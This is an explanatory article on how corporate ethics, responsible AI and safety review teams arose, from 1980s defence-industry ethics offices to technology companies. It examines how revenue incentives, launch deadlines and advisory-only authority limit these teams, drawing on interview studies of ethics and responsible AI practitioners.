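# How corporate ethics and safety review teams are formed and shaped by company incentives

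## What corporate ethics and safety review teams are and where they came from

Corporate ethics and safety review teams are groups of employees who examine what their own company makes or sells and warn it about possible harm. In a technology company, they might find that a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, that a recommendation system spreads false news, or that an AI model gives usable help with building a weapon. Revenue from the same products pays the reviewers' salaries, and the executives who hear the warnings are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Much of the research on these teams is about how much this arrangement limits what they can do.

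A team's influence depends largely on what it may do after it finds a problem. Some teams have only advisory authority, so they can recommend a change or a delay that someone else may refuse, while teams with blocking authority can stop or delay a product unless a named superior overrules them.

### Five kinds of team

Companies publish little about who reports to whom, and job titles vary, so the reporting lines given here are typical ones and have exceptions.

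An ethics owner is an employee who coordinates ethics work across a company, usually without control over the product teams. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, took the term from corporate usage, in which a project's "owner" oversees it across divisions without being solely responsible for it. They found that companies had not settled where the job belongs. Some ethics owners thought they should report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, and others to a more outward-facing one, such as the chief executive or chief legal counsel. In either position, ethics owners normally have only advisory authority.

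Responsible AI teams do narrower and more technical work. They assess AI products for unfairness, privacy loss or misuse, for instance by testing whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people. They then advise the engineers on remedies. Most report to a research, engineering or legal executive. Some companies require the team's approval for a short list of sensitive uses, but on ordinary products the team only advises. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a literature review, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to this work.

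At social media companies, platform integrity teams work against spam, fake accounts, coordinated manipulation and dangerous posts. They usually report through the product or engineering organisation, while the people who write the content rules often answer to a policy or legal executive. Integrity staff can remove a post or an account under existing rules without asking anybody, but they need the agreement of the executives who run the product to change how the feed ranks posts if the change would cut the time people spend on the site.

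Some companies also invite academics, campaigners or former officials to sit on an outside advisory board. The members usually advise the executive who convened them, who also decides what information they see. Nearly all such boards have no power to bind the company. The Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 is a partial exception, since its rulings on individual posts are binding, though its recommendations on general policy are not.

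Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have safety review groups that test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The groups compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that specifies which safeguards are required when tests find dangerous abilities. A group typically reports its findings to the chief executive or another senior leader, who makes the decision, sometimes with oversight from a board committee, so the group's role is formally advisory. The framework can give the findings more force than ordinary advice because the company has said in advance how it will respond to bad results, although the company wrote the framework and can change it.

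### From defence contractors to technology companies

The idea of employing someone to look after a company's ethics predates all of these teams. In the United States it took hold in the defence industry during the 1980s, when investigators were pursuing large contractors over procurement fraud and Congress held hearings on $600 toilet seats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Timeline of Business Ethics and Compliance* dates the first business ethics office to 1985, at General Dynamics. That July, President Reagan asked David Packard, the chairman of Hewlett-Packard, to lead a commission on defence management. In February 1986 the commission suggested that self-governance might curb misconduct where federal regulation had reached its limits.

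Representatives of 18 contractors met that spring and drafted the principles of the Defense Industry Initiative (DII). By July, according to DII's own history, 32 companies had pledged to follow them. Signatories promised to adopt codes of ethics, train their employees and let them report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. The staff they appointed to do this were the first large group of corporate ethics officers. DII's *1996 Annual Report to the Public and the Defense Industry* (1997) includes a survey of 38 ethics directors. Of these, 37 wrote or revised their company's code of conduct, 33 conducted training, and 28 answered or oversaw a telephone hotline.

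Two years after the founding, Pentagon officials disclosed that 37 of the 46 signatories were under investigation, in at least 250 cases. *Defense Firms' Self-Policing Hasn't Closed the Ethics Gap* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) presented the figure as damaging to the idea of self-policing. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigations are not convictions and some of the conduct may have come before the pledge. The newspaper also described an omission that is stronger evidence. The companies had agreed no standard for gathering secret information about rivals and military customers, and the scandal of 1988 was about the trade in that information. Gary Edwards, who ran the Ethics Resource Center in Washington, said that senior managers at some two dozen contractors had discussed the danger intensely. Most did nothing, because they assumed that their competitors would not restrain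 their own marketing staff and that they would lose contracts if they restrained theirs. The initiative's director denied that anyone had left the subject out on purpose but conceded that there might be "a blind spot". The signatories amended the principles to cover the subject only after the federal investigation.

In 1991 the US government gave organisations a financial reason to run compliance and ethics programmes. That November, a chapter on sentencing organisations took effect in the guidelines that the US Sentencing Commission sets for federal judges. A judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, generally the largest of the gain, the loss or a figure in a table, and then adjusts it using a culpability score. The score rises if, for example, managers took part in the crime or obstructed the investigation. It falls if the organisation had an effective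 compliance and ethics programme, or if it reported the offence, cooperated or accepted responsibility. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history published by the Commission, repeats the common view that these rules helped to create the job of ethics and compliance officer.

Of the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between the fiscal years 1992 and 2021, Grilli and colleagues count only 11 that received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Nearly 90% had no programme, which they take as a sign that lacking one may contribute to prosecution. This cannot be determined from the sentencing data, because the data exclude companies that were never charged, and 70% of the organisations sentenced had fewer than 50 employees. Large companies probably benefit earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Department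 of Justice announced in 1999 that prosecutors would consider a company's compliance programme in that decision.

The ethics officer post still spread among big firms. *Ethics officers gaining acceptance*, a summary of a survey of the 1991 Fortune 1000, reports that 65 of 205 responding companies had an ethics officer, and lists past legal infractions, the sentencing guidelines and the DII among the reasons. Only 21% of the companies replied, and those with an ethics officer may have been more likely to do so, so the true share was perhaps lower.

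Chandler (2014), in *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity*, found that between 1990 and 2008, events that disrupted a whole field of companies determined when a firm created the position of ethics and compliance officer. The resources it then committed depended on events specific to that firm. A company could therefore appoint an officer in response to a scandal elsewhere and give the role few resources until it had a scandal of its own. Appointing an officer also did not guarantee good conduct. Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, cites Volkswagen and Wells Fargo as examples.

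Technology companies went through a similar sequence a generation later. Between 2016 and 2018, journalists, academics and employees exposed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit campaign, and racial bias in face recognition and in software that scores defendants before trial. They also exposed technology companies' work on tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their job existed. Unlike the defence industry's officers, they had no sentencing rule that rewarded their employers for listening to them, and no established measure of whether they were doing the job well.

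### How ethics structures spread, and what they can leave unchanged

Sociologists use the term "institutional logic" for an industry's shared assumptions about what counts as success and as a good reason for acting. At a newspaper, an editor might judge a story by its importance to the public, while an advertising manager might judge it by the readers it draws. Both are reasonable by their own logic. A reviewer who wants to hold back a profitable product faces the same conflict with colleagues who measure success by launches and users.

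Isomorphism is the process by which organisations in a field become alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell distinguished three forms: coercive, mimetic and normative. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic copying happens when managers are unsure what works and follow others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes through professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. In the defence industry, for example, several hundred people, some from companies that had not signed the principles, gathered in October 1986 at the DII's first Best Practices Forum to compare codes of ethics, training and monitoring. From 1991 the ethics directors had their own annual workshop.

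An organisation can copy an office without changing the work around it. Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the departments and procedures society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. These structures often conflict with efficiency, and close inspection would expose the conflict, so managers inspect lightly and leave staff to work things out informally. Their example is a hospital that treats patients but tries to ignore its cure rates.

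The DII's audits were somewhat like this. Outside accountants checked each company's answers to a questionnaire about its programme. They had to comment to the company's board on how well its procedures worked, but they did not judge the programme's quality or effectiveness in their formal opinions. From 1995, a company could instead provide a certificate from one of its own officers. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, and thought it relied on people acting in good faith. An ethics team can be sincere and hard-working and still have little effect on what its company sells.

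Ethics washing is a harsher charge because it concerns motive. It means using ethics statements or teams mainly to improve a company's reputation or avert regulation. A clear example would be a company that appoints a head of ethics a week before its chief executive testifies to Congress, mentions the appointment in the testimony, and gives the new head no budget and no part in launch decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish motive so easily. As Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch, so the public may hear about a team's failures but not its successes.

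### What a delay costs, and who pays

Simple arithmetic can be enough to make a company reject good advice, even without bad faith or decoupling. In an invented example, a company is ready to launch a product, and its reviewers ask for four more weeks of testing. The testing would cost the company $40 million in lost sales, but it would cut the chance that the product causes $2 billion of harm from 5% to 1%.

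Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Launching now carries an expected harm of $100 million (5% of $2 billion), and waiting reduces it to $20 million (1% of $2 billion). Society therefore gains $80 million from the delay. Even if the company's lost sales are counted as a loss to society, waiting still produces a net gain of $40 million.

The company's own sum looks different because other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose that lawsuits, fines and lost customers would make it bear 10%. Waiting then saves the company $8 million and costs it $40 million, so it launches. In general, a company that looks only at its own accounts will wait if

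*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

where *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the company, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with the delay, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of waiting. With these numbers *s* would have to exceed one half.

An honest reviewer inside the company faces this calculation too. Even if her estimates are right and everyone accepts them, she is still asking an executive to spend $40 million to save the company $8 million. The authority to block a project helps her only to a degree, because the superior who can overrule her weighs the same costs and savings. If she loses such arguments often enough, she has a reason to object only when the company itself stands to lose more than the delay would cost, and in those cases a well-informed executive would have waited anyway.

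In real decisions, executives may also care about the harm for its own sake, and valued staff may threaten to leave over a reckless launch. The probabilities would be guesses, which are much easier to dispute than a missed launch date. The share *s* also changes. A company that has just had a scandal probably expects to bear a larger share of the harm from the next one, which would fit Chandler's finding that firms put resources into the ethics post after their own trouble. A rival close to launching a similar product has the opposite effect, because each week of delay then costs the company more. The defence executives Edwards described in 1988 reasoned about their competitors in much the same way.

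## A 2019 interview study of ethics staff in Silicon Valley

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 current or former staff of well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or principals whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken technology workers who supervised nobody. Most had a strong background in computer science, a few had business or social science degrees, and one came from the humanities. The researchers also used written sources and ethnographic fieldwork, spending time among the people they studied and sitting in on meetings of ethics owners.

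The researchers asked whether ethics, once it became somebody's job, could challenge the assumptions that had got these companies into trouble. They were tentatively pessimistic, and thought companies risked absorbing the ethics work into those same assumptions.

### Why the jobs existed and where they belonged

Companies had created most of the posts in response to public scandals, and ethics owners had to turn outside criticism into procedures for their colleagues to follow. One ethics owner, at a company that sells software to other businesses, turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic customers. She also looked for ways to reconcile the clicks that brought in revenue with a sounder idea of how users benefited from a service. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish this work from public relations because ethics owners were meant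 to change what happened inside the company as well as answer its critics.

Ethics owners disagreed about which executive they should report to partly because they disagreed about what ethics covered. Legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design teams all did similar work. Interviewees often found it easier to say what ethics was not. One said it fell outside whatever regulation covered, and that the lack of regulation made it logistically easier to do. Another recalled an argument over whether a potential client's project fitted the organisation's goals, and said the argument had really been about "the mechanics and politics".

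Ethics owners looked for work that the company was able to do but that no department was yet doing. This gave them somewhere to start, but it limited them to what existing departments had left undone, which did not include decisions about how the company made money.

Informants often justified spending on ethics work as a way to avoid losses. One said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". They focused on losses partly because investors push technology companies to grow so quickly that many are huge before they develop mature internal processes, and by then the discussion is about limiting risk. Another informant had noticed that as companies matured, responsibility moved up from engineering and data science managers, who in his view acted for ethical reasons, to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who in some countries are legally liable.

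The argument that ethics work saves the company money is effective when a lawsuit is likely, but it gives an executive no reason to accept a costly delay that would mainly benefit the public.

Ethics owners also had to persuade colleagues whose rewards depended on other things. One of them listed these as revenue, launches and the time people spend on a site or app. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, someone raised the problem of including a measure of ethics in annual personnel reviews. In Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019), Moss and Metcalf wrote that moral victories "can look like punishment" while questionable products earn large bonuses. This is plausible because reviewers can easily see a launch's date and revenue, but an engineer who talked her team out of a harmful feature has little to show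 except a product that shipped late or not at all.

### Meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism

Metcalf and colleagues traced much of what they heard to three institutional logics. They say the three are hard to separate because each supports the others, and they do not claim that these are the only ones in the industry.

In the study, meritocracy means the belief that success reveals ability and that able people can apply their ability to almost anything. A company that hires the best graduates of the top schools will therefore assume that its staff are good judges of right and wrong. One ethics owner spoke of "really good people working in all of these companies". Engineers did have knowledge needed for ethical judgements, since they could tell whether a product was technically capable of causing a suspected harm. But this also let them dismiss concerns as unrealistic,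 and the same confidence in their ability made it easy to dismiss legislators who got technical details wrong.

Meritocracy assumes that good people make good decisions, so it favours measures that help individuals decide, such as codes of ethics, statements of principle, training and checklists. It leaves less room for outside review, or for the idea that the organisation itself is at fault, because any failure looks like one person's mistake. Moss gave a practical objection in a Marketplace interview, *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*. Many teams told the researchers that before a release they met and thought hard about what could go wrong, but he pointed out that people in a room find it very difficult to imagine what could go wrong for someone whose life is unlike theirs.

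Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. In ethics, it means believing that harm comes from imperfect technology and that a more ethical product is simply a better one. A senior management consultant told Metcalf and colleagues that a company would have no issue with its AI "if your data is all good" and if it had checked for fairness, corrected for bias and kept proper records. This belief encourages companies to look for the right set of tests and procedures, or "best practices", and to build software that measures bias.

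Such tools can find real faults, but they are much less useful when a product does what its designers wanted. At a seminar reported in *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, Moss said that many of the most intractable social effects come from products that work exactly as intended. For example, a bias test can find unequal error rates in a face recognition system, but it cannot settle whether the police should use even an error-free system to scan a peaceful protest.

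Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market decides which ideas deserve to succeed, and therefore limits what a company can do about ethics. Some informants said cynically that market success "trumps ethics". A former social media executive was more hopeful, and thought companies would respond if people stopped using services with harmful designs. His argument works best when the people harmed are also customers. In the Marketplace interview, Moss gave the example of a ride-hailing company that knows a great deal about its passengers but very little about bus users in the same neighbourhoods. The bus users are affected as the company's cars multiply, but they aren't customers, so they can't put pressure on the company by leaving.

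Under this logic, ethics owners felt pressure to propose only measures that would not reduce profits. A senior leader in a research division described the limits of advisory authority, saying that if a procedure was a roadblock that added no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried that his company would be at a disadvantage if it followed "rules that kind of don't even exist". Defence contractors had a similar worry in the 1980s. Senior officers also felt bound by fiduciary duty, their legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Some regarded this as an ethical duty in itself.

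Under market fundamentalism, companies therefore tend to favour measures that are cheap or plainly reduce legal risk, and to resist changes to the business model. At a video site funded by advertising, ethics staff could probably get the company to adopt a checklist for assessing whether the recommendation system treated different groups of video makers equally. They would have much more trouble getting it to stop rewarding the product team for minutes watched. Some informants concluded that the market itself had to change, and wanted regulation because companies already took legal risk seriously.

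### Routine failures and copied remedies

According to Metcalf and colleagues, ethics work that fits these logics too comfortably can go wrong in two ways.

The first is that ethical failures come to seem normal. Companies often use a method from business risk management, estimating the legal, financial and reputational damage a product might do and deciding how much of it they can accept. Harms below that level then become routine. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, which she described in NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They consider the technology companies' position worse because NASA had at least defined some losses as intolerable, such as the loss of life or of a mission, while technology companies had no such formal boundary and admired people who broke rules. Citing a study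 of risk officers at banks, they also warn that ethics procedures may backfire.

The comparison is suggestive. The article identifies conditions in which an ethics procedure at a technology company could lead staff to tolerate a harm they would otherwise have stopped, but it contains no case of this happening.

They call the other pitfall "blinkered isomorphism", in which companies facing the same uncertainty copy one another but can copy only what they see. They mostly see a rival's scandal and its public response, such as a set of principles, a blog post or a new ethics team. A company's decision not to launch a harmful product stays internal, as does the argument that persuaded its executives. Companies therefore learn to avoid the last scandal, and the whole industry can overlook everyday harms that never made the news.

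In these conditions, visible effort becomes valuable in itself. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results", and a consultant conceded that the outcome could look like ethics washing. Metcalf and colleagues say at one point that companies seldom share their successes, but at another that companies publicise successes and play down failures. They most likely mean that companies advertise ethics programmes but keep quiet about particular decisions, good or bad. If so, the remedy would be for companies to publish more about their decisions, including the embarrassing ones.

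### The 2020 report on the same job

Moss and Metcalf (2020), two of the three researchers, published a longer account, *Ethics Owners*, through Data & Society, a research institute that boyd founded. *Ethics Owners* describes six tensions in the job and focuses more on the daily work. Colleagues who build the products may not think of ethics as part of their own work, and some treat the ethics owner as a compliance officer or a nuisance.

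Companies rely on measurement, but the usual methods often cannot measure the effect of an ethics owner's work, so most interviewees wanted better metrics. They also had data about users but hardly any about everyone else, although their job required them to understand a product's effects on society as a whole. Scale was another difficulty, because technology companies are good at building one thing that works everywhere, while ethical harms depend heavily on local circumstances. A procedure that helps one team may therefore be useless to another in the same company.

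Moss and Metcalf also found that ethics owners find it easier to argue for a change that limits harm than for one that would benefit users. This fits the argument that ethics work saves money, since a company can estimate the cost of a lawsuit it avoids. The business model also matters, because practices that suit a company selling directly to the public may not suit one that sells to other businesses. The remaining tension arises when an ethics owner's personal convictions differ from the company's.

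In their view, ethics owners cannot resolve these tensions and must work with them while protecting the company's profits. Moss said at the Stanford HAI seminar that the job "isn't so much to make the company ethical" as to make the company's ethics work in many different ways. That is a more modest aim than challenging the industry's assumptions.

The report's recommendations most directly address companies' blind copying of one another. Moss and Metcalf want ethics owners to publish case studies, discuss failures, collaborate with civil society groups and press for measures that give credit for social benefit. Some ethics owners were already exchanging cases half in secret at informal gatherings, and Moss proposed regular meetings where employees could talk frankly without clearing their remarks with the press department. Companies have reason to resist, since a candid account of a harmful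 product that nearly launched could turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper.

### How much the interviews can establish

Seventeen interviews with well-placed informants are enough to show how people in a new job describe it, but too few to show how common any experience was. Metcalf and colleagues usually write that "many" or "some" informants held a view instead of giving a count. Nearly all the informants had some ethics responsibilities, so the study provides little evidence of how product managers would have explained ignoring or accepting their advice. It also covers only large companies with a strong presence in California.

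A more serious limit is that the researchers did not measure what happened to the products. The article documents a resemblance between the ethics practices companies chose and the assumptions common in the industry. To show that this resemblance made the practices weak, the researchers would have needed to track which product decisions ethics staff changed. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that it was "too early to know" whether the new efforts would make companies more ethical. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a later study based on 26 interviews, treats new ethics practices and their effect on products as separate questions.

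Companies' secrecy about products they decided against also makes the argument harder to test, because researchers are least likely to hear about the cases most likely to contradict its pessimistic conclusion. An ethics owner who had persuaded executives to give up a profitable product might be forbidden to discuss it.

Later writers have sometimes stated the finding more strongly than the study did. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), which draws on the study, concludes that tech ethics "is being subsumed" into the way companies already do business, an outcome that Metcalf and colleagues had called a risk.

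It is also uncertain how much of the explanation lies in beliefs. O'Mara (2023), in *Can Firms Act Morally?*, is similarly sceptical of change from within technology companies, but she emphasises the practice of paying staff partly in shares, which ties their income to the company's performance and discourages activism. An employee with a large holding has a reason to keep quiet about a harmful product even if she thinks meritocracy is a myth and markets are often wrong. Education and argument might weaken beliefs but would do little to change how staff are paid. Metcalf and colleagues' informants complained about performance reviews as well as attitudes, but it is impossible to tell from the interviews whether incentives or beliefs mattered more.

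Metcalf has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of the consultancy Ethical Resolve. According to Stanford HAI's short biography, *Jacob Metcalf*, the firm provides ethics services that help clients make decisions in line with their values. Such a consultant could gain if companies came to believe that their own staff were not handling ethics well. But consultants can also sell checklists and procedures, which the article criticises companies for relying on. Metcalf's interest is a reason to look for confirmation from other researchers, but only a weak reason to doubt what the informants said.

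### The argument for working within company logics

An ethics owner might reply that she has to start from what her colleagues already believe. Metcalf and colleagues call this approach "in part, well reasoned". Engineers know how to work through a technical problem, so they are more likely to join in if ethics is presented as one. They might dismiss a lecture on justice as someone else's responsibility. Since most ethics owners cannot give orders, a modest procedure that teams follow may prevent more harm than an ambitious one that they ignore. One informant said the processes they were building had flaws but were "at least" something.

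Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020), an essay by Moss and Metcalf, goes further in defending procedure. It distinguishes four things people mean by "ethics" in the technology industry: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Outside critics usually want justice, while companies are best equipped for compliance, which covers documentation, testing and review. Compliance is the main way an organisation makes everyone take part and makes somebody answerable for the decision. Moss and Metcalf argue that the bolder demands for justice are probably impossible to meet without it. They admit that a rigorous process can still produce an unjust result, as when a social media company reviews its moderation decisions carefully but applies its rules unevenly and without regard to context.

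This defence is strongest where procedure leads to decisions that the company would not otherwise have made, and weaker where ethics owners have learned to propose only changes that require no sacrifice from the company. The two situations can look the same from outside, and perhaps to the ethics owner herself. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics workers as "ethics entrepreneurs", people who lack organisational support and have to negotiate change with one colleague after another. Someone in that position has good reason to begin with small requests, and may never build up enough goodwill to make a large one.

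The guide based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the article's best example of what translating ethics into company terms might achieve. A software company that screens its customers may have to refuse revenue, which a checklist for engineers usually doesn't require. Metcalf and colleagues do not report whether the company ever turned a customer away because of the guide.

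## What responsible AI practitioners report about incentives and support

In 2019 Metcalf and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether companies' new ethics jobs would do much good. Researchers have since interviewed and surveyed many more of the people who hold such jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025, including two in 2019 and 49 in 2024.

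Deng and colleagues found that companies had made responsible AI work more formal, which is clearest in studies from 2023 onwards. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development, a complaint that appears from the earliest studies to the latest.

### More procedures, but little priority

Many practitioners in the early studies had never tested for bias. Those who had done so sometimes found a bias by chance or after an informal chat with a colleague, and some employers told staff to deal with public scandals instead of looking for problems. From 2023, more practitioners described established tests that they ran routinely. Companies also created specialised posts, such as responsible AI engineers and policy analysts, and set up committees to oversee the work. A few employers began to count good documentation of AI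 models towards performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint about personnel reviews that Metcalf and colleagues heard.

Some of this shift may come from a change in who took part in the studies. Once a company has jobs with "responsible AI" in the title, researchers can find the people who hold them on LinkedIn, so later studies probably include more people from companies with formal programmes. Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence that companies changed what they did.

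A company can make reviews compulsory but still treat them as a low priority and give reviewers too little time to do them properly. Practitioners in many of the studies worked to deadlines and budgets set by product teams, and some could check for bias only superficially. Their teams were understaffed, and companies tended to assign engineers to building models first. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Many practitioners were frustrated, and some said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources. Others feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, which would be an example of decoupling between practice and results.

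Start-ups and small businesses offer even less support. Crockett and colleagues (2021), also in the review, found that practitioners in such companies understood why they should test their models for bias but had little opportunity to do so while the business was struggling to survive. Large companies at least have dedicated teams. Much of the interview research covers large companies, so it probably describes the better-supported part of the industry.

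### What persuades managers to support the work

Deng and colleagues describe four incentives that practitioners used, or hoped to use, to win more support from managers. The first is making the work easier, for instance with testing tools that fit into what engineers already do. The second is long-term profit and the company's reputation. The third is customer demand. Some teams working on explainability (making an AI system's decisions understandable) gained support only once customers visibly asked for it. The fourth is regulation, including laws that have not yet taken effect. Appeals to regulation work particularly well in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have influence.

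These motives all affect how a company weighs a delay against a possible harm. Easier tools reduce the cost of the work. Regulation and worries about reputation raise the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, and customer demand means a more careful product could earn more revenue. An ethics worker has a much weaker business case to offer a manager when the people at risk are not customers, no law protects them and the press is not interested.

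Hadley and colleagues (2024) described companies that adopted ethical practices only when these suited the business. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies thought that arguing for ethics on the basis of profit was more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. A team that wins its budget by promising to save money also gives its managers a reason to cut that budget if the savings do not appear.

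### Three studies of the barriers

Three interview studies describe in more detail how low priority affects practitioners' daily work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines how company structure and culture help or hinder responsible AI. The researchers worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, the team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes interviews with 24 practitioners, including engineers, lawyers, project managers and organisational psychologists.

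The team distinguished between current, emerging and hoped-for practice. Current practice was what the organisation as a whole did. Emerging practices were ones that individual employees had created but the organisation had not fully adopted. For hoped-for practice, the researchers asked which structures and processes practitioners would like to see in future, and what it would take to get there. The emerging practices show that sometimes an employee has already worked out a better way of doing things, and the difficulty lies in getting everyone else to adopt it. The team's recommendations still needed testing, and one of the researchers offered them as a starting point for experiments in a post for the Partnership on AI, *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners*.

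Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila conducted 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the people they interviewed were current or former ethics workers at technology companies with about 6,000 or more employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers identified three main barriers to ethics work: companies organise their work around product launches, judge it by numerical targets and frequently reorganise their teams.

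For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked for eight companies. Half were at companies that mainly sell to other businesses and half at social media companies. Ahlawat and colleagues built on the earlier studies, and they summarise the main obstacles that Rakova and colleagues found as weak decision-making structures without accountability and projects chosen haphazardly in reaction to events. They wanted to know how far ethics staff had overcome these obstacles and how that had affected products.

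### One concern, from discovery to launch

None of these studies followed a single concern all the way through a company, but together their accounts suggest what might happen to one. In a hypothetical example, a video site is building an AI model to recommend new video makers to viewers and plans to launch it in three months. An engineer on the responsible AI team suspects that the model recommends speakers of a minority dialect less often than others whose videos are just as good.

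Ethics staff first have to find out which models exist, because few companies require product teams to tell them. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed therefore spent much of their time getting to know product teams. Even then, some teams kept their release dates secret. Records of existing models were often incomplete, and sometimes nobody understood a whole model because its original developers had left. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. This is a tiny sample of personal contacts, but it suggests that some product teams never hear about the responsible AI teams that are supposed to advise them.

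Reorganisation makes the search harder because the engineer learns about the company from colleagues who may move. One intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. If the video site moves the recommendation team to another division, the engineer may lose contact with the one colleague who would have told her about the model.

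If she does hear about it, she has to measure the problem, but the site doesn't record which dialect people speak. Ethics staff in this position have used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. She also needs access to the model, which the product team has little reason to arrange. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had to write programs that collected data from outside a product because the product team hadn't provided a way to test it as users would experience it.

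After a month she finds that the model recommends speakers of the dialect 15% less often than comparable video makers. The product team asks how large a gap is acceptable. Engineers asked a participant in the study by Ali and colleagues a similar question, whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research provides an answer. But the product team has a very clear target for its own work, which is to increase the time people spend watching videos. This is the site's "North Star" metric, the main number a company uses to judge progress.

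A ratio is hard to compare with a target for viewing time, and the company will launch unless someone shows that it should not, so the engineer bears the burden of proof. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Ethics staff may also face the fear that fairness will make a model less accurate. One ethics worker, whom the researchers call Dave, often heard this fear but said that his suggestions did not make models worse in practice.

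The launch date becomes the main difficulty once the engineer proposes a remedy. She would like the site to collect more videos in the dialect and retrain the model, which would take four months, but the launch is two months away. The product manager controls the money and the schedule, and he may well agree with her. Ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues mostly found product teams friendly, but a team that liked a suggestion could still say it had no time for it. Leaders set launch dates partly to exceed investors' expectations. Several participants said products were much easier to change during early design, yet teams often consulted them only after training the model.

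At that stage a quick fix is attractive. The site could, for example, leave the model as it is and add a rule that ranks a few videos in the dialect higher. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of several such fixes, including a company-wide list of blocked words that broke other systems. One participant thought product teams would choose this kind of fix nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved.

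If the engineer thinks the rule is inadequate, she can appeal to a more senior manager, but a former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. A lawyer would be a better ally. According to a participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, one lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any amount of disagreement among executives. The engineer's chances therefore depend on whether the site's lawyers think a gap between dialects could be illegal discrimination, which has little to do with how much harm the gap causes.

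Most likely, the site launches on time with the quick fix, and the product manager agrees to retrain the model for a later release. Ethics staff do negotiate such compromises, and the later improvements sometimes arrive. But if the company reorganises again before the model is retrained, the next product manager will inherit the launch targets and may not know about the promise.

### Ethics entrepreneurs and personal risk

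The engineer in this example has to rely on persuasion, and Ali and colleagues call such a person an ethics entrepreneur. The term adapts an idea from the sociologist Paul DiMaggio, who argued in 1988 that new institutions arise when organised people with enough resources see a chance to advance interests they value highly. Ethics workers often have the interests but lack the resources, which helps explain why their successes are uneven.

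Ethics workers need much of their skill for dealing with colleagues. One interviewee, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them build a better product. Ethics workers spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the products that most need attention may get the least. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

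Relying on individuals to raise problems also shifts the risk of an unwelcome objection onto them, which Ali and colleagues describe as the individualisation of risk. Without a compulsory review to blame for a delay, colleagues are likely to blame the person who raised the problem. That person also loses time she could have spent on the targets that decide her promotion. If she keeps quiet and the product later causes harm, she may be the one who knew about the problem.

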